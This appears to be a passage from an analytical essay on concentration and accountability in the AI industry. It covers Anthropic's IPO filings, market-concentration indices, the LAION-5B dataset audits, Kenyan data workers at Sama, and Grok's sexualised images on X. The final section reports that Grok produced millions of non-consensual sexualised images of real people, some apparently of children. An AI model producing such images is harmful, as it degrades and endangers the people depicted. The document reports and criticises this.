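Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to publish its main contracts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual separation between financial stakes and voting power. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. Shortly before the sale,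 Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Amazon and Google therefore have little power over Anthropic as shareholders, but they have other ways to influence it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the 33 documents attached to the prospectus that the companies selling computing power to Anthropic also lend it money and buy its shares. Google committed up to $40 billion in April (Fortune, 2026) and can make $30 billion of that depend on revenue targets. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and accepts up to $42 billion of debt in place of rent. It normally charges 9% interest, which it adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the chip prices.

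The spending commitments have grown. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The Google and Amazon commitments together are 33 times the minimum that FTC staff had reported. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put Anthropic's total cloud commitments at $475 billion or more. Another large supplier is SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models and belongs to the same group as the social network X. Anthropic must pay its suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its own customers can reduce their spending or leave at short notice.

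Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through cloud companies. Their online marketplaces, which bill customers and take a fee, accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

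AI Now was right, then, that even a very successful developer would depend on the largest technology companies. Its 2025 claim that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon has held up less well. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and another $9.7 billion on computing for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, reported a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for those six months. A profitable developer has more ways to reduce its dependence. Anthropic already divides its orders among several suppliers and plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, but smaller developers do not have these options.

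The listing made Anthropic more accountable to investors. It has to report to them regularly, and they can sue if it misleads them. These rules exist to protect people who buy shares, and someone harmed by an AI system cannot use them to demand an explanation. Ordinary shareholders also cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

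### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

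The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the US Justice Department define a market as highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

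Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world market for cloud services in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these three shares add up to 1,410. Many smaller firms held the remaining 38%, none with much more than 4%, and the squares of their shares add at most about 150 points. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in 2024 that Nvidia had between 70% and 95% of the market for AI chips.

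| Layer | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13%, others about 4% or less | 1,410 to 1,560 |
| AI chips, low estimate | Nvidia 70% | At least 4,900 |
| AI chips, high estimate | Nvidia 95% | At least 9,025 |

The index for cloud services is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, while the index for AI chips is far above it. These results do not depend much on the exact figures. Even if Microsoft has since gained two percentage points and Google three, all from smaller firms, the index for cloud services is still below about 1,720. In the chip market, a single firm with a 43% share is enough to put the index above 1,800, so the market will stay highly concentrated unless Nvidia loses a very large part of its business to chips from Amazon, Google and other companies.

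The agencies can presume that a cloud merger is harmful even if the index stays below 1,800. If Amazon, with 29% of the market, bought a competitor with 3%, the index would rise by 2 × 29 × 3, or 174 points, and stay below 1,800. But Amazon would then have 32%, so the agencies would presume harm under the 30% rule.

The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. "Cloud services" includes storing company emails and personal photographs, which many firms can do. Few firms can supply enough chips in one place to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time), so an index for that service alone would be much higher. FTC staff did not define a market in the legal sense, which a court would have to do before using the index.

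The index also treats every firm as independent. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a correction for companies that own parts of each other. Suppose, hypothetically, that Google had 20% of the market for models and Anthropic had 30%. A full merger would add 2 × 20 × 30, or 1,200 points, to the index. If Google merely owns 13.7% of Anthropic and has no say in running it, the correction adds 0.137 × 20 × 30, or about 82 points, so on this measure the cross-ownership that worries critics is a modest problem. Google still has slightly less reason to compete on price, because it receives part of Anthropic's profit and so loses a little less when a customer moves from Gemini to Claude.

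But O'Brien and Salop's correction covers only the incentive to compete. It leaves out the $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes Google for computing, the revenue targets in their funding agreement, and Google's knowledge of its partner's plans. This kind of dependence can be severe or mild whether the index is high or low, so a regulator has to read the contracts as well as count the firms.

### Whether open models spread power

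Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. A company that can do this need not accept another company's terms, but David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that open models are a poor answer to AI Now's argument. They granted that open systems can be more transparent and easier to reuse and adapt, but someone who downloads a model still needs chips and data centres to run it at scale, and rarely gets the training data or the means to train a successor. The largest companies also make the programming tools that most developers use, such as Meta's PyTorch, so outside work on open systems readily fits into those companies' products.

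The *Nature* article also objected to the word "open". FTC staff likewise describe openness as a matter of degree that depends on whether a developer releases training code and data as well as parameters, and on what its licence allows. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models but required very large competitors to ask for permission to use them. A company that calls such a model "open source" may gain goodwill, and perhaps lighter regulation, without giving up much control.

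Later events count against part of the argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on reasoning tests. DeepSeek stated that the final training run of the underlying model used about $5.6 million of computing, excluding earlier experiments. In 2026 companies in China, France and the United States offer capable open-weight models, the best of which are only months behind the best closed ones. Stanford University's AI Index calculated that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The ranking of the leading developers also changes. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier.

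These signs of real competition between developers make it hard to claim that a few firms can set whatever terms they like for users of models. They are much weaker evidence of competition in chips and data centres. When developers compete harder, they buy more computing, and the suppliers earn more whichever developer wins. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that open models may fail to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones. So Widder, Whittaker and West were largely right about infrastructure but underestimated how much open models would help customers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, for example, can keep using it even if the developer raises prices or changes its terms.

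People who put catastrophic risk first often object to open-weight models for a different reason. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it, and users can remove its safeguards. If future models could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing them openly would give that ability to more people. People with this view see some advantage in having few suppliers, because governments can monitor a handful of chip makers and data centres more easily than thousands. Critical researchers can reply that governments must also be willing to confront those suppliers, which may become harder as the suppliers grow.

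### Researchers who depend on the firms they study

*The Steep Cost of Capture*, by Whittaker, argues that the same control of inputs gives technology companies influence over academic research. Academics who cannot afford to study the most capable systems can take jobs at a technology company, accept its grants or free cloud computing, or study smaller systems. Whittaker compared the result to the Cold War, when American military funding shaped which questions scientists asked. Companies can influence research even if nobody falsifies a result, because a researcher who expects to need the same company's help next year may choose a less awkward subject.

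In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift of AI research towards industry. About 21% of new doctoral graduates in AI went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Free cloud computing lets universities do work they could not otherwise pay for. But Marciniak warns that it may also steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make their results harder for others to reproduce.

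These figures show that researchers depend on industry, but they do not measure how much that dependence changes what researchers publish. Gebru's dispute with Google is one documented case of pressure, and it concerned the company's own employees. Testing the broader claim would require comparing the topics and findings of researchers who take company money with those of similar researchers who do not. Open-weight models have also reduced the dependence since Whittaker wrote, because academics can examine the inside of a downloaded model without asking its developer. They still cannot do this with the most capable closed models, whose safety claims most need checking.

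### Proposed remedies

Merger control is the most familiar remedy, but it has been a poor fit for these partnerships. Between 2024 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships in the FTC study and concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation under British law. Companies can also acquire a competitor's staff without buying the competitor. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive in 2024, and Google and Amazon made similar deals with Character.AI and Adept. Legislators could require approval for large investments that come with computing contracts. But FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of both funding and computing for the developers they studied, so a long review might hurt the developers more than the cloud companies. Merger control also does not address a market position that a company already holds,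 such as Nvidia's.

A stricter proposal is to bar companies that rent out computing power from also developing models. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A cloud company without models would have no reason to withhold chips from developers or copy their methods, but it could still charge them high prices, and they would still depend on it. Separating the businesses would also lose some efficiencies, since a company like Google designs its chips, data centres and models to work together, and Marciniak accepts that such integration can lower costs. The law would need an exception for developers that build data centres for their own use, or it would block one of the few ways they can avoid depending on cloud companies. A milder rule could address the specific dangers that FTC staff described by forbidding cloud companies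 to pass a customer's confidential information to their own model teams and requiring them to offer comparable terms to rival developers.

Governments could also pay for computing power and give researchers access to it. The usual objection is that they can't match the companies' scale. In 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national computing resource for AI research, while Anthropic alone spent almost four times as much on research computing in six months. A public data centre would probably also run on Nvidia's chips, so part of the budget would go to the firm with the most market power. AI Now itself is wary of "public-interest AI" being used to justify giving taxpayers' money to the industry. These objections rule out a plan to match the leading companies, but they matter less if the purpose is, as Marciniak proposes, to let universities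 test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Checking a model usually takes far less computing than training one, though for closed models the researchers would also need a legal right of access.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose collective bargaining over data. They reason that because copying information costs almost nothing, its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. Writers and researchers have earned a living partly because of copyright and partly because extracting the value from a large body of text was hard. AI makes this easy, which makes information more valuable to the companies that process it without raising the income of the people who produce it. A single journalist has no bargaining power because leaving out her articles hardly changes a model. An organisation that represents most journalists could refuse access to all their work and then negotiate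 over payment, reporting and permitted uses.

Competition law is an obstacle to this plan, since sellers who jointly set terms may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and his co-authors therefore want governments to create an exemption. They also recognise that producers would have to stop companies from getting the same material without permission, which is difficult when so much of it is already public. Requiring every developer to buy licences could also make the market for models more concentrated. The largest companies, such as Google and OpenAI, could treat the cost as an ordinary expense, while a small competitor or a university might have to give up. Bargaining organisations could reduce that danger by charging according to a developer's revenue, with low or no fees for public research.

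## Training data and data workers: LAION-5B and Sama

Besides chips and data centres, developers of large models need huge amounts of text and images, and people to label some of this material by hand. They gather most of it from the web, usually without asking the people who made it or appear in it, and often buy the labelling from contractors in poorer countries. Researchers and journalists have closely examined LAION-5B, a public dataset that a German non-profit assembled from the web, and Sama, a contractor whose workers in Nairobi labelled text for OpenAI and moderated posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook.

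### How researchers audited LAION

LAION-5B pairs more than five billion images with text, mostly the short descriptions that website owners attach to pictures. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learned from these pairs how words relate to pictures. As Gizmodo explained, the dataset contains only the descriptions and links to the images, not the images themselves. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION's sponsors included Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

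Many developers believed that a large enough dataset makes up for poor quality because correct image-text pairs average out the errors in others. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether hateful text also makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. They compared LAION-400M, an earlier set of about 400 million pairs, with the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion. They drew 3.2 million descriptions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and ran them through pysentimiento, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aimed at particular people, or aggressive. They flagged a description if any of the three probabilities exceeded 50%, and defined the "hate content rate" as the percentage flagged.

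The rate was 0.298% of descriptions in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper gives a more cautious figure of 12% because it compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller set (0.304%) with the bottom for the larger one (0.341%).

The difference is too consistent to be due to chance, but the size of the dataset may not be the cause either. LAION discards image-text pairs that do not seem to match, and it applied a looser standard to the larger set. Birhane and her co-authors mention this as a possible cause, and also suspect that LAION drew more heavily on the worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Some of Pysentimiento's scores are also questionable. For example, it gave a 90% probability of hatefulness to a political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. The audit is good evidence that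 enlarging a dataset does not by itself reduce the share of hateful content, but weaker evidence that it increases that share.

Birhane and colleagues also checked LAION's own safety filter, which examines only the images. About 6% of the pictures it marked as unsafe had descriptions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those it passed. The filter still let through inoffensive pictures with descriptions of sexual violence against women.

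In 2024 Birhane and colleagues tested 14 models that match images to text, some trained on the smaller LAION dataset and some on the larger. They showed each model standard portraits from the Chicago Face Database and had it choose among labels that included "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal". According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which reviews earlier audits, the larger dataset made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men as criminals. In some smaller models, the larger dataset reduced these probabilities by 20% and 47%, according to Birhane and her co-authors. They also found that more data made the models less likely to label people as apes.

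More data therefore made some models worse in one respect and better in another. The percentages are relative changes, which can be large even when the original probability is low, and the researchers supplied the word "criminal" themselves. Most products do not use such models this way, although a company that searched security footage for "a criminal" would be doing something very similar. The mixed results give regulators more reason to test the finished model in its intended use than to limit the size of datasets.

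### Child abuse images in the dataset

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Hendrix (2023) reported that more than 1,000 of them had been verified. According to Fortune (2023), the observatory's chief technologist, David Thiel, began looking that September after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in the public dataset's descriptions. Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises copies of known images. The observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify the material and report the links to the police.

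Until then, researchers had mostly thought that image generators produced child abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concluded that developers had also trained models on real abuse images. The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the pairs in LAION-5B, but each records a crime against a child, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) noted that a small number of them may be enough to help a model create many more. The researchers also thought the dataset contained far more of these images than they had found.

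LAION took its datasets offline when the findings appeared, saying it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content", according to The Blaze. It published a cleaned version in August 2024. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that LAION had removed thousands of links. The cleaned version protects developers who download it, but does not change models already trained on the original.

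Thiel thought AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset. But LAION had received a warning in 2021, when Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe reported pornography and other explicit images in LAION-400M. Nobody had the authority to make LAION investigate further before it published LAION-5B, which was more than ten times as large.

### Open and closed datasets

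Outsiders could discover all this only because LAION had published its data. LAION built LAION-400M as an open substitute for the undisclosed dataset behind CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text. OpenAI and Google kept their image datasets closed. Thiel scanned only LAION's data, so other datasets may contain the same kind of material.

LAION was embarrassed, while companies that may have collected the same web pages in secret were not. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that watched the episode could reasonably conclude that publishing a dataset brings criticism and lawsuits that secrecy would avoid. Researchers also keep examining the datasets they can access, and *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) audited LAION-5B again four years after its release.

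However, publishing every dataset would be a poor remedy. A public list that includes links to child abuse images can help people who want to find them, and some training data contain private information. Publication also does not give auditors the resources they need. Downloading the English part of LAION-5B takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and her co-authors observe that checking such a dataset takes more resources than assembling it. They want public bodies and others to provide independent auditors with computing power.

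In 2026, developers still disclose much less about their training data than the LAION audits required. The EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law has required a similar high-level summary since January 2026. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on what they reveal, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers had added new questions. The researchers also found that training data was one of the areas where companies revealed least.

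An artist can learn from a summary that a developer collected images from a particular website, but Thiel could not have used one to find illegal images because he needed the links. A better rule would require developers to give approved auditors confidential access to the data and to check images against databases of known abuse material before training. The auditors could then ask questions, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, without the developer publishing anything dangerous. Access would still achieve little if a developer has what Bender and Gebru's paper called documentation debt and no longer knows where its data came from.

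### What Sama's workers did

Sama is a San Francisco company with most of its workforce in East Africa. It describes itself as an ethical AI company. Its clients have included Meta, Microsoft, NASA and Walmart.

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo described Sama's work for OpenAI in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. OpenAI wanted a program that could recognise violent, hateful and sexually abusive text, to keep such text out of training data and away from ChatGPT's users. The program had to be trained on labelled examples, so in late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts with Sama worth about $200,000. A few dozen workers in Nairobi began to read and sort passages describing child abuse, murder, torture and suicide. Sama disputed parts of TIME's account.

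| Subject | TIME's account | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to workers | Available at any time from trained therapists |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered its buildings, managers and quality checks. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot project in which it had collected images for OpenAI, some of them illegal.

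Sama's work for Meta was larger. Sama moderated content for the company from 2019 to March 2023 and continued other work for it until 2026. According to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023), Sama did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Moderators viewed pictures and videos that users had reported and decided whether to remove them. TIME found pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell. Moderators later told a court that they earned about $2.20 an hour while those in other countries earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One man said that nobody had warned him what the job involved. On his first day he watched a video of militants forcing five men to dig their own graves and then killing them.

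The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of the moderators who sued. Many still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder or major depression about a year after leaving the work, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. People who join a lawsuit are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common such injuries are among all moderators, but it is strong evidence that a large number of people were ill. Meta and Sama deny the workers' claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

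### The workers' own accounts

Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from journalists, lawyers and company spokespeople. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, helped start the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers choose the questions, interview colleagues and publish the results under their own names. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary for the project, Richard Mathenge traces how conditions at Sama led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. He had led a team at Sama that labelled text for OpenAI. Another contributor, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, moderated Facebook posts and wrote about colleagues who became dependent on drugs.

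The project's contributors are activists as well as witnesses, and they did not choose their interviewees at random. But they know things that a survey by strangers would probably miss, and many workers have reason to fear talking to anyone else. The moderators' own statements are not entirely one-sided. In court papers quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, they described insomnia, panic attacks and flashbacks, but also said the work mattered because it kept violent material away from children and the families of the dead. They wanted treatment and better conditions, and many had taken the job because they were poor.

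Fairwork (2025), an outside research project that scores employers' working conditions, assessed Sama after the company stopped moderating content. In 2023 Fairwork first gave Sama zero out of ten, then raised the score to five when the company promised 24 changes. Two years later the score was three, because Fairwork could not confirm seven of those changes. Sama paid more than the legal minimum and had improved its contracts and overtime rules. But workers without a current project could wait unpaid for the next one, and several said they were afraid to complain. Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers and did not seek a representative sample. Sama had refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or survey the whole company.

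### Wages and alternatives

Comparing Nairobi wages with American ones can be misleading, because prices and other wages in Kenya are lower. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and feared that it would raise the cost of housing and food for everyone else. Jobs are also scarce. Fairwork cites an unemployment rate of 11.9% among young Kenyans, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services. If Kenyan labour became more expensive, clients could move the work elsewhere or automate it. People who took a job at Sama presumably thought it better than their alternatives.

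The last two points are serious. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Those workers are unlikely to think Meta's exit made them better off.

Janah's point about distortion is harder to accept for a company with about 3,000 workers in a city of several million people. Better pay would also have cost OpenAI little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Another $2 an hour would have roughly doubled many workers' pay and cost about $32,000. Sama's lowest monthly wage in Kenya rose to about $238 in August 2025. Fairwork says this is still below independent estimates of a living wage because Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

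The argument from alternatives also assumes that people know what they are choosing. Others should respect a worker's choice to accept a dangerous job for the money, but someone who learns about the danger on the first day has not had that choice. One lawsuit accuses Sama of misleading job advertisements, which the company denies. Even a worker who knew the risks and thought the pay fair may need medical treatment afterwards, and the case for making somebody pay for it does not depend on whether the wage was too low.

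### Whether Meta can be sued in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, led more than 100 colleagues in an attempted strike in 2019. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that Sama fired him for putting its relationship with Facebook at "great risk". In May 2022 he sued both companies in Kenya's labour court, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre, and in March more than 180 moderators sued as well. They said that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

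Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was registered in the United States and Ireland and did not employ the moderators. Motaung's lawyers answered that Meta sold advertising in Kenya and that Facebook depended on the moderators' work, according to the ruling published by Kenya Law (2023). In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case.

In the moderators' case that June, Justice Byram Ongaya went further and called Meta their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), a statement by Foxglove, a British group that supports the workers. Nothias, who has written a history of the Kenyan lawsuits, explains that the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software. The judge also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. The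 two sides then tried mediation, which failed. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that another ruling in December 2023 cleared Meta of contempt of court for not paying the moderators.

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal decided both of Meta's appeals about jurisdiction, holding that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya (Kenya Law, 2024). In a separate decision, it set aside Ongaya's orders about working conditions because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Campaigners often cite the phrase "true employer", but after that decision the phrase cannot safely be treated as settled law.

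In the latest ruling in these cases, in April 2026, the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators (Capital FM, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). It also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. In Bovens's terms, the moderators now have a forum that can make Meta, Sama's client, explain itself. But more than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether Meta must pay anyone.

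In another case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of spreading posts that incited violence during the Tigray war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when they sued. Sama stopped the moderation work three months later. If courts rely on the presence of a local centre, a company can make itself harder to sue by closing the centre early. Motaung's argument about advertising revenue is more useful to future claimants, because a company cannot easily give up that revenue.

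### How subcontracting separates control from responsibility

The difficulty in assigning responsibility here comes from the contract between Meta and Sama, since each company's contribution is fairly clear. This differs from Nissenbaum's barrier of many hands, which describes harms that nobody can trace to a particular contributor. Meta decided what moderators had to review and which software they used, and it could end the work. Sama recruited, paid and dismissed them. A moderator who wanted more counselling or higher pay had to ask Sama, whose budget depended on what Meta paid. When Motaung organised a strike, Sama treated the risk to its relationship with Meta as a reason to fire him. OpenAI relied on the same division in its reply to TIME, which left pay and mental health care to Sama.

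A client can also end its involvement by ending the contract. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of doing this in 2026 instead of correcting the harm. Confidentiality agreements strengthen the separation between client and workers. In a lawsuit that Muthoni reported in August 2026, 30 former Sama workers say they labelled sexual and violent recordings, including some from Meta's camera glasses, to train Meta's AI. They want the court to cancel agreements that forbid them to discuss the work even after leaving. Companies have good reason to keep users' recordings confidential, but a worker can describe an injury or an illegal task without revealing who was in a video.

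The most direct remedy is to make client and contractor jointly liable for unpaid wages, unsafe conditions and medical care. The client can usually afford to pay and can change the terms that caused the problem. A client that may have to pay for treatment also has a reason to limit workers' exposure to violent material. Joint liability would raise the cost of outsourcing, and some clients might leave, but that is a better reason to keep the duty modest and predictable than to impose none.

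Kenya's government has favoured the opposite approach. Fairwork reported in 2025 that Parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, workers who challenged the bill say that President Ruto announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab, which supports these workers, called in November 2026 for compensation and stricter regulation of outsourcing. A country that competes for outsourcing contracts will find such rules hard to adopt alone. If clients' home countries imposed similar duties on them, clients could not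 escape those duties by moving the work from Nairobi to another city.

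## Grok's sexualised images: one owner of a model and a social network

Meta and OpenAI could both say that their contractor, Sama, was responsible for the workers in Nairobi. xAI had no contractor to blame when its chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on X (formerly Twitter) in the winter of 2025–26. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X, which now belong to his company SpaceX. If accountability fails mainly because many firms share the work, it should have been easy to hold Musk's companies accountable for these pictures.

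### How the images spread

In the summer of 2025 xAI released a "spicy mode" for pornographic content. In December it let Grok edit photographs that users uploaded, and made this function available on X. Jaruszewski (2026) explained in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that a user could now have Grok put a woman in a bikini without her consent or knowledge. From late December users did this to well-known women and to children. One target was Ashley St. Clair, a right-wing influencer who has a child with Musk. When she publicly criticised Grok, users made more pictures of her, including a sexualised one of her as a 14-year-old. She said X took twelve hours to remove that picture after she complained.

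The first public explanation was a message Grok generated about weaknesses in its safeguards. Nobody at xAI had to take responsibility for that text, so it was an odd version of what Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat. Musk made light of the complaints by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. X then warned that users who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same penalties as if they had uploaded it.

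Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, other governments opened investigations, and the company stopped non-paying users from making or editing images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that people willing to pay could still do so, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. By mid-January X had promised that Grok would stop undressing real people in countries where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). But in June, Wired journalists still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

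### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated how many sexualised images Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. It sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. If the same share holds for all 4.6 million, Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. About 0.5% of the sample appeared to be sexualised images of children, which gives a total of roughly 23,000.

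For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found and *n* is the sample size.

| Category | Share of sample | Estimated total | 95% margin for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 65% | 3 million | ± 30,000 |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 0.5% | 23,000 | ± 4,500 |

The second estimate is proportionally much less precise because it rests on only about 100 pictures. These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for pictures that the software misclassified, or for the fact that nobody can reliably tell whether a person in a generated image is 17 or 19. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of victims.

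X had sued CCDH in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case, so a separate count is useful. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. It counted only women, which partly explains why its figure differs from CCDH's, but both analyses put the total in the millions.

X was also slow to take the images down. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

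### What common ownership changed

xAI set Grok's limits partly through a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Virginia's attorney general, who has sued Musk's companies, quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age.

Building Grok into X made the harm worse. A nudification website, which turns ordinary photographs into nude ones, has to attract its own visitors, who then have to post the picture elsewhere to humiliate the person in it. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the result underneath, where her followers could see it. The company then kept the function for subscribers, which in the words of Virginia's lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable". A complaint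 about an image on X went to a company whose owner was promoting the tool that made the image.

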